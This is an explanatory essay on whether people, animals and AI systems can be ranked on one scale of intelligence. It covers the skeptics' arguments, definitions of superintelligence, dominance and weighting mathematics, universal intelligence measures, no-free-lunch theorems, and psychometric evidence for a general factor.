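# Is There a Single Scale of Intelligence? Evidence from People, Animals and Language Models

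## What the skeptics claim and what "a single scale" could mean

People often say that one child is more intelligent than another, or that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a frog. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make similar comparisons with machines when they speak of "human-level" AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually a system that matches people across most mental work) and superintelligence, which is beyond human level. Many warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe use these terms. Some skeptics reply that the terms are confused. They see intelligence as a bundle of many abilities, so they think there is no single scale on which to place people, animals and machines, and no human level for machines to pass.

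Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave one of the best-known versions of this reply. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he wrote that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He was criticizing a picture he found in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence is a straight line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. It is very easy to imagine extending such a line past the genius.

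### No ladder

Kelly argues first from biology. Naturalists before Darwin ranked living things on a ladder with humans near the top, and many people still picture evolution as a climb from fish to reptile to mammal to us. Kelly prefers a disk-shaped chart by the biologist David Hillis, with the earliest life at the center and every living species on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans have all come through three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so none is "more evolved" than the others. Kelly says there is likewise no ladder of intelligence.

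That "likewise" is only an analogy. Cheetahs and snails have been evolving for the same length of time, but cheetahs are faster. Evolving for equally long doesn't settle whether species can have more or less of a given trait.

His challenge about animals is harder to answer. Kelly argues that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a dolphin from least to most intelligent, and he knows of no scientific evidence for such an order. Researchers have many measures for many kinds of animal thinking, but no common one. He also says that squirrels remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He gives no source for the figure, but his point holds even if the true number is smaller. One such ability is enough to show that humans are not ahead of squirrels in everything.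 If it also showed that "smarter" has no meaning, we would have to stop saying that people are smarter than squirrels.

Kelly says that calculators already beat us at arithmetic and search engines at memory, and he expects future AIs to exceed us in many more ways. But he argues that "no one entity will do all we do better." He compares this with the industrial revolution. After 200 years, machines as a class outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He also cites the engineering maxim that a design cannot be best at everything at once.

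This forecast is hard to reconcile with his main claim. Predicting that no machine will do everything better than people makes sense only if we know what such a machine would be like, and most speakers would call that machine smarter than humans. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes something close to it, a mind like a human one that answers faster and matches people in every other respect.

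*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is far better than the blogger at all of them, and therefore far better at the job. This relation is called dominance: one mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain considered and better in at least one. A mind's profile is the list of its ability levels, one for each domain, and we can check whether one profile dominates another without adding up the levels.

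One commenter on the post wrote that we know pretty well which skills make a center fielder, but asked whether we understand the components of intelligence as well.

Kelly allowed that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is above zero. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial thinking, none of them general-purpose, and that part of his forecast has aged poorly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists some of what AI has done since. OpenAI's entries alone include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. This range is wider than his forecast of narrow kinds of thinking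 would suggest, but it does not refute the prediction that no single system will do everything better than we do.

### No neutral way to add abilities up

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the skeptical case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are very many possible goals and environments, so to get one number, someone has to sort the tasks into types, give each type a weight, score the system on each and combine the results. They hold that every such choice is arbitrary, and that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

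The skeptics' examples are meant to challenge the use of human abilities as the standard for intelligence. Almost all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea, the Earth's crust or interstellar space. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Marking down a language model because it does nothing in a desert without a power source is about as fair as marking down people because they swim worse than dolphins.

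Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few people would make even where it is strong. "Familiar" intelligence resembles ours. On a single scale, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle would rank far below us because of that error. They compare the mistake to a person being fooled by an optical illusion, which nobody counts as proof of low intelligence. They also caution that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad ability.

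They do not dismiss broad superhuman ability as meaningless. They borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between "savant" systems, which mix superhuman strengths with real deficits, and a superintelligence, which would have no significant deficits compared with us. They consider the broad category that includes savants much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks, because we will probably keep some strengths over a machine built so differently from a brain. That seems a good reason to expect mixed profiles for a while, but we can't estimate from it how large the remaining human strengths would be or how long they would last.

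The argument about arbitrary weights also has a limit. If one mind leads in every domain on a list, any set of positive weights ranks it first, so Models X and Y give the same winner. The choice of domains still matters, because a machine that leads a fish in every listed domain might no longer do so if electric-field sensing were added.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years a leading AI researcher at Meta, objects on different grounds. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the remark and the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that the apparent generality of human intelligence is an illusion. He said people are bad at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. In an earlier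 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he made the milder claim that "AGI" is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized."

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the problems it learns from, but his claim was about what the architecture can do in principle. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that a species evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

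LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They deny that humans can do either. They argue that our finite memory, time and attention limit us to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards.

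Both arguments have merit, but neither settles how minds compare. If "general" means able to compute anything with unlimited time and memory, then all general minds are equally capable, and so is an old laptop with enough storage. Kelly objected to this kind of argument in 2017 because computing systems that are equivalent in theory can differ enormously in speed. And even if humans can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems, a machine could still outperform us on every problem in that fraction.

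### What the definitions require

The definitions the skeptics have in mind go back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Good argued that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion." In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outdoes humans in cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest." Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both definitions.

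Good's definition requires dominance over every human by a wide margin. Bostrom's requires near-dominance, since "virtually" allows a few exceptions. Neither definition mentions a total score. The words "far" and "greatly" require some measure of distance within each domain, but not a way to weigh skill at chess against skill at poetry.

Bostrom has used similar wording for decades. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most brilliant people "in practically every field," and counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community." This is a test of near-dominance, which a big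 organization fails however much it gets done in total. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, uses "intelligence" to mean a "panoply of cognitive capacities," including social intuition and creativity.

Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of Bostrom, explained in a lecture why a definition of superintelligence should mention "many domains". Computers have long outperformed us in narrow areas from arithmetic to chess, so a definition without that phrase would make a pocket calculator superintelligent.

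Recent statements follow the pattern. A signatory of the October 2025 call to halt superintelligence research, writing in Asia Times, described the companies' goal as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the head of Microsoft's AI division, described AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a somewhat less general system, one "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields," and names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. "Most" is weaker than "virtually all," so it matters more which fields are the exceptions.

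Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of human-centeredness applies to "domains of interest," because these are the domains that interest humans. Human-centeredness is a defect in a general theory of intelligence, but much less of one in a comparison with humans, which has to start from the things humans do.

The single scale that the skeptics criticize does appear in Bostrom's work, though. He defines superintelligence by domains but often describes its arrival as movement along a line. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote, he places current AI far below the human baseline on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability," and describes it later matching one human and then all of humanity combined.

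### Four meanings of "a single scale"

In its fullest sense, a single scale of intelligence ranks all possible minds. It would place an octopus, for example, above, below or level with a chess program. An ordinal scale gives only the order of minds, while a cardinal scale also gives the distances between them. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially requires a cardinal scale. Genewein and colleagues describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" whose endpoint is a theoretical ideal called Universal AI.

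Psychologists who study human test scores usually mean something much more limited, a general factor (g), which is the statistical dimension that captures what the tests in a battery share in a given population. Some also make a separate claim, the common-cause reading, that g reflects one real mental capacity that produces the correlations between test scores.

The remaining sense is dominance. It can rank some pairs of minds, but not pairs in which each mind is better than the other at something.

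The general factor needs explaining because people often mistake it for one of the other three. The correlation between two tests is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely people's scores on them move together. If the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.5, a person who is one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average in vocabulary will, on average, be half a standard deviation above average in arithmetic. If scores also follow the usual bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the better vocabulary is also better at arithmetic only about two times in three. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

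Now take four tests, each pair of which correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (its average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The total variance is then 4. Next, look for the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads people out the most, with the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal: one half each. The variance of that sum is a quarter of everything in the 4-by-4 table of correlations, which holds four 1s and twelve 0.5s. That makes 10/4 = 2.5. Statisticians call this number the first eigenvalue and the weighted sum the first principal component. With equal correlations there is a shortcut:

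1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and 2.5 / 4 = 62.5% of total variance.

For ten tests that all correlate at only 0.2, the same shortcut gives the leading dimension an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which is 28% of the total variance of 10. That dimension still stands out, since each of the other nine has an eigenvalue of 0.8, but nearly three quarters of the differences between people lie outside it. A positive manifold always yields a leading dimension on which every test counts positively, so how much that dimension leaves out is more informative than whether it exists.

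Factor analysis, a related method, first separates what each test shares with the others (common variance) from what is unique to it. In the four-test case, one factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each test reproduces every correlation in the table, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That factor accounts for 50% of the total variance and 100% of the common variance. The same table has now produced 62.5%, 50% and 100%, so saying that g "explains" some percentage of the differences is not very informative unless we know what it is a percentage of.

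This arithmetic does not identify a cause. Across houses, floor area, number of bathrooms and kitchen quality probably all correlate, and an analyst could extract a general factor from them. Much of that factor would arise because richer buyers pay for more of everything, so there need not be a single property of the house that causes the others.

Factor analysis also cannot place a mind from outside the group on the scale. A factor describes differences among the people tested, so an ability they all have to the same degree contributes nothing to it, however remarkable. Human vision is a good example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that vision takes extremely complex processing and makes up a huge part of most people's cognition, yet it is not at all clear that it belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles.

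With the four senses apart, the skeptics turn out to disagree with one another.

| | Ranking of all minds | General factor among people | One capacity behind it | Machine dominance over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Denies it | Does not discuss it | Denies it: a mind is a society of many kinds of thinking | Predicts that it will not happen |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Deny any non-arbitrary one | Doubt its reach: they hold that skills correlate poorly | Doubt it | Think near-dominance unlikely |
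| LeCun, with Goldfeder and colleagues | Deny that any mind can be good at everything | Do not discuss it | Deny it: human intelligence is a collection of specialized capabilities | LeCun expects it |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their empirical claim that human abilities correlate poorly from the psychologist Howard Gardner. The positive manifold counts against this claim, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. Even if every human ability correlated perfectly with every other, we would still have no agreed way to weight abilities when comparing a person with an octopus.

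LeCun says general intelligence does not exist, but *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent." That would be dominance over humans. He and his co-authors want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which comes close to dominance too. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that we cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. It would not need to hold every skill at once, so it might still be worse than humans at some tasks until it learned them.

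## What logic and probability say about ranking minds with many abilities

Kelly is right that once minds differ in more than one ability, some pairs have no natural order, but other pairs may still have one.

Suppose we score minds from 0 to 10 on planning and on language. Mind A scores (9, 3) and mind B scores (5, 6), so neither dominates the other. If we combine the two scores into a weighted average, which mind comes out ahead depends on the weights. At equal weights, A gets 6 and B gets 5.5. If planning counts for 0.25 and language for 0.75, A gets 4.5 and B gets 5.75. B leads whenever the weight on planning is below 3/7. A third mind, C, that scores (10, 7) beats both A and B at any positive weights.

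Dominance also doesn't depend on the choice of units, as composite rankings do. If we score language from 0 to 100 instead, A has 30 and B has 60, and "equal weights" now favor B. C still leads both. Dominance requires only an ordinal scale within each ability.

Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order. The Princeton CITP reply to Kelly argues that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass us in one dimension after another rather than at a single moment. For a long time neither people nor machines would rank above the other, even if machines eventually come out ahead in every dimension.

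### How often one mind dominates another

A partial order is not much use if it leaves almost every pair unordered. If two minds are drawn at random from the same population and compared on ten independent abilities, the first has an even chance of leading on each, so it leads on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. The second mind has the same chance, so in about one pair in 500, one mind leads on all ten.

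When abilities are positively correlated, one mind is much more likely to beat another at all of them. Suppose the ten differences between the two minds follow the bell curve and correlate with each other at 0.5, as they will if the abilities correlate at 0.5 in the population. We can model these differences by drawing eleven independent numbers from one bell curve and subtracting the first from each of the other ten. The results correlate at exactly 0.5 because they share the subtracted number. They are all positive only if the first number is the smallest of the eleven, which has a chance of 1/11. With a hundred abilities, the chance is still 1/101, while for independent abilities it is negligible.

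The other source of dominance is a large gap. Suppose one mind comes from a population with a higher average on all ten abilities, which are again independent and equally spread out in both populations.

| Gap on each ability, in standard deviations | Chance of leading on all ten | Chance of leading on at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
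| 4 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

So dominance requires either correlated abilities or a large enough gap between the populations. A large gap is enough even when the abilities are unrelated within each population. The last column is closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which allows a few exceptions. At middling gaps, this near-dominance is much easier to reach than full dominance.

These figures compare a mind with one random opponent, while Good's definition requires beating every human. If the bell curve still applied at such extremes, the best of eight billion people at a given ability would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, so a machine would need to be higher than that on each ability. The figures also apply only if the same mind has the advantage on every ability. If the other mind is far ahead on even one, as the squirrel is in its memory for acorns, full dominance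 is almost impossible.

### When different weights give the same ranking

When neither of two minds is at least as good as the other at every ability, ranking them requires weighting the abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Among people, the choice matters less than one might expect. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that if many tests correlate positively, composites with different positive weights correlate almost perfectly, provided the weight isn't concentrated in a few tests.

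For example, suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. One composite weights them equally, and the other weights them in proportion to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The two composites correlate at 0.99 and would put about 95% of random pairs of people in the same order.

Even composites with no test in common can agree. If each averages k different tests, and every pair of tests correlates at r, the correlation between the composites is

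r / (r + (1 − r)/k).

When the correlation r between tests is 0.5, two composites of five tests each correlate at 0.83, and two composites of twenty tests each correlate at 0.95. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each test and keeps what the tests share. If r is 0, the tests share nothing, and the two composites are uncorrelated however many tests go into them. If r is only 0.05, composites of five tests each correlate at 0.21.

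How much a test counts in a composite also depends on its correlations with the other tests, not just its published weight. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) points out that when standardized tests get equal weights, the ones that correlate more with the rest contribute more to the variance of the total. If two of three equally weighted tests correlate at 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, each of the first two contributes 39% of the variance and the third contributes 22%. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) warns that one of four components with a stated weight of 25% could contribute little or nothing to an index if its scores barely vary or don't correlate with the others.

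Wilks's result applies to members of a population in which the tests correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Models X and Y would usually rank two humans in the same order if both models drew on many positively correlated tests. The result doesn't help us compare a human with an octopus, or A with B above if they come from different kinds of minds. Those rankings still depend on the weights.

### A score over every possible environment

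Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking a list of abilities by including everything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula. The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. An environment could be a chess game or a game of guessing coin tosses. The agent's score is

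Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

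Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They note that IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

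The measure gives narrow agents low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it plays one fairly complex game superbly but would fail at nearly everything else. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Nobody can compute the scores exactly, because K is not computable, but in principle the formula puts every agent on one cardinal scale.

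One problem is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a shift of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings maximum reward forever and any other brings none. Some reference machines give that environment nearly all the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on the first move. With the right machine, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed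 to get the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, so we could require a natural one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that short programs can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

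The preference for simplicity has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them.

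Leike and Hutter prove that we can't rank agents by dropping the weights and asking which ones dominate across all environments, because no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever behave differently, there is a computable environment that leads them to the point where their choices differ, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. The second agent therefore can't dominate the first, however foolish the first is, even if it is a rock that always does nothing.

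Some people object that definitions of superintelligence cover only domains that interest humans. I think the best reply is that some restriction is necessary, because minds can't be compared across all possible domains.

### How fast a mind learns, and how evenly it performs

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance on tasks doesn't measure intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely handle anything new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its amount of experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled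 is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's definition can reverse a ranking based on performance. A system that knows a lot but learns slowly outperforms a novice that learns quickly on today's problems, but may do worse on next year's. The definition still requires choosing tasks, and Chollet says that intelligence is always tied to a scope of application. His ARC-AGI benchmarks use abstract puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

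Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how capable an agent is from how general it is. They plot the share of tasks the agent solves at each level of difficulty. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality is high when the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. To measure it, they take M, the same area with each point multiplied by its difficulty, and compute

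spread = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1 / spread.

Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5 and its spread is 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25 and its spread is 5, so its generality is 0.2. This second agent may solve all of these tasks in half the subjects and none in the rest.

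Unlike g, this measure describes one agent and needs no population, so a person can be very general even when g is weak. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze problems to 496 people, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the total variance, yet some individuals were very general. On letter-series puzzles, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but missed easy ones of other kinds.

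The measure also implies that if two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task the other solves. Perfectly general minds could therefore be ranked on a single ordinal scale without weights. But this requires the same measure of difficulty for all the minds being compared. Remembering thousands of acorn sites is hard for a person and apparently routine for a squirrel, so a difficulty scale based on either would make the other look erratic.

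### Can a generalist beat specialists?

Kelly also argued that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Some writers support this with the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version for search, an algorithm looks through a finite set of options and learns each option's value only by trying it. Every search algorithm has the same average performance over all possible assignments of values to options, for any number of tries (not counting repeats) and any way of scoring the values found. A similar result holds for learning algorithms and their errors on cases outside the training data, under certain conditions on how we score errors.

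A small example shows why. Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and someone opens them one at a time, looking for a 1. Whatever order she uses, she finds a 1 on the first try in four of the eight possible fillings, on the second in two, and on the third in one. In the remaining filling, all three boxes contain a 0. The order makes no difference because, when all eight fillings count equally, the boxes she has opened don't help her predict what is in the others.

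The No Free Lunch theorems depend on averaging over all possible problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that by the same mathematics, an algorithm that searches uphill is as good, on average, at finding the lowest point as one that searches downhill. The theorems show that an algorithm succeeds to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert, who proved the first of them, stresses that they are not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely.

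According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the no-free-lunch result holds for a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Real problems rarely meet this condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps, for example, produces noise rather than a map of another mountain range. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems we care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit them well. This is an assumption about which problems occur, as Wolpert would point out, but people rely on the same kind of assumption whenever they learn from experience.

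The neuroscientist Erik Hoel concedes most of this. In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he says he doesn't want to rely on the theorem itself and proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain or network to one task makes it worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that outdoes every species in that species' own habitat, one hardier than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. In his view, such an organism can be defined but not built.

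Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument based on limited resources. A system that divides finite energy among more tasks has less for each, and training a network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at all of them. They doubt that one AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

This argument holds only if the competitors have similar resources. A generalist that divides 100 units of some resource equally among 50 tasks has 2 for each. It loses to a specialist that puts all 100 units into one task, but it can beat 50 specialists that have 1 unit each. So even if every machine faces trade-offs, they may limit machines only well above human level. A reader of Hoel's essay offered speed as an analogy, since machines can be far faster than people even though nothing can outrun light.

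The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that human mental resources are limited for reasons that don't apply to machines. A bigger brain uses more energy, gives off more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons can't shrink much further before random misfiring drowns out their signals. Evolution also selected us for reproducing and getting along in groups, which takes different skills from large-scale engineering. Software can run on more hardware, and it may be able to switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other in a brain.

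The post also argues that human abilities correlate positively, whereas Hoel's trade-offs should make them correlate negatively. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because abilities could correlate positively across people even if every brain faces trade-offs. Size and kitchen quality, for example, correlate across houses even though every buyer has to trade one against the other.

Given the same budget and equally good methods, a specialist should at least match a generalist at the specialist's own task, unless practice on other tasks helps. Whether such practice helps current AI systems is an empirical question. But a generalist can also use specialists. A system that passes chess positions to a chess engine plays chess as well as the engine does, and its ability profile depends on what the whole system can do, regardless of how its parts divide the work. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge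 that a broad system could match specialists by containing them.

Hoel later added a note to his essay saying he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks without the separate modules he had described, and he expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime.

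## Human test batteries: what correlates, and why

For more than a century, psychologists have found that mental abilities correlate positively across people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children with good grades in one subject tended to have good grades in the others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* traces the idea of a general factor, g, to this observation. Spearman proposed that every test draws on g and on something specific to that test, s, and he invented factor analysis to estimate how much each contributes.

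### How strong the correlations are

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) studied 1,091 people from one Scottish birth cohort. At about age 70 they took ten tests, including arranging blocks to match a pattern, recalling a story and repeating digits backwards. All 45 correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.16 to 0.62. The leading dimension accounted for 43% of the total variance (an eigenvalue of 4.29). Most of them had also taken an intelligence test at age 11, and those scores explained about half the variance in g, or general cognitive ability, almost sixty years later.

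These results are typical. The psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 data sets for a 1993 book, and Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, credit this work with making the existence of g widely accepted. They say g usually accounts for around 40% of the total variance in test performance. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give 40 to 60% for the same measure.

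Psychologists usually describe the variance outside g with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has three levels. The top level is g. The middle level consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems), crystallized knowledge (using what one has learned), short-term memory, processing speed and visual-spatial ability. The bottom level consists of more than a hundred narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. The number of broad abilities is not settled. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* counts nine, and *Beyond Simple Averaging* counts sixteen. So the variance outside g comes partly from broad abilities that several tests share, and partly from narrow abilities and measurement error that affect only one test.

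That remainder is large. If g accounts for half the variance of a vocabulary test, the scores of people with exactly the same g will still have about 71% (the square root of one half) of the spread in the whole population.

The choice of tests can affect g, which Carroll described as "flavored" by its ingredients, but the effect seems to be small if the tests are varied. In 2004 Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues compared the general factors from three separately built batteries taken by the same people, and found that they correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with one battery of only four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. These are correlations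 between estimated factors, with measurement error removed, so people's actual totals on two batteries would agree somewhat less.

To test whether g is a product of Western schools and tests, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for it in existing data from non-Western countries that had not industrialized. According to *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an account by one of the two researchers on the site of the test company RIOT IQ, they analyzed 97 data sets from 31 countries, with 50,103 people in all. In 71 data sets, the first analysis found a single factor. The other 26 first yielded several factors, but in 23 of these a second analysis found one general factor behind those factors, bringing the total to 94 of 97. Warne and Burningham warn, in a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), that their study cannot be used to compare levels of ability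 between societies.

*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a smaller study that collected new data. In it, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive. Tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words correctly, were especially closely related to g.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel took from Gardner the claim that human skills correlate poorly. That claim is therefore wrong about the skills in these batteries, but it could still be right about skills the batteries leave out.

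### Gardner's intelligences, savants and brain damage

Howard Gardner's 1983 book *Frames of Mind* proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic, for recognizing and classifying living things. The strongest argument for his view is that most batteries consist of short puzzles and questions like those in school, so a positive manifold may show only that school-like skills are correlated. However many such tests we give, we can't learn from them whether a gifted dancer is also good at calming an angry customer. Gardner relied instead on evidence that abilities can be separate, including strokes that destroy speech but spare musical skill, and savants, who have one extraordinary skill and low ability in most other respects.

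In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's proposal by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests were all strongly related to a single general factor. The musical and bodily tests were much less related to it, and intrapersonal ability was hard to measure. These results count against eight independent intelligences, but they support Gardner's suspicion that the usual batteries exaggerate how closely human talents go together. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes his theory as still disputed because it has little empirical support.

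Savants are only weak evidence against g, because a correlation describes a tendency in a population and allows for some people with very uneven profiles. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, the difference between a person's two standardized scores has a standard deviation of 1. About one person in 22 therefore scores at least two standard deviations higher on one ability than on the other, and about one in 370 scores at least three higher.

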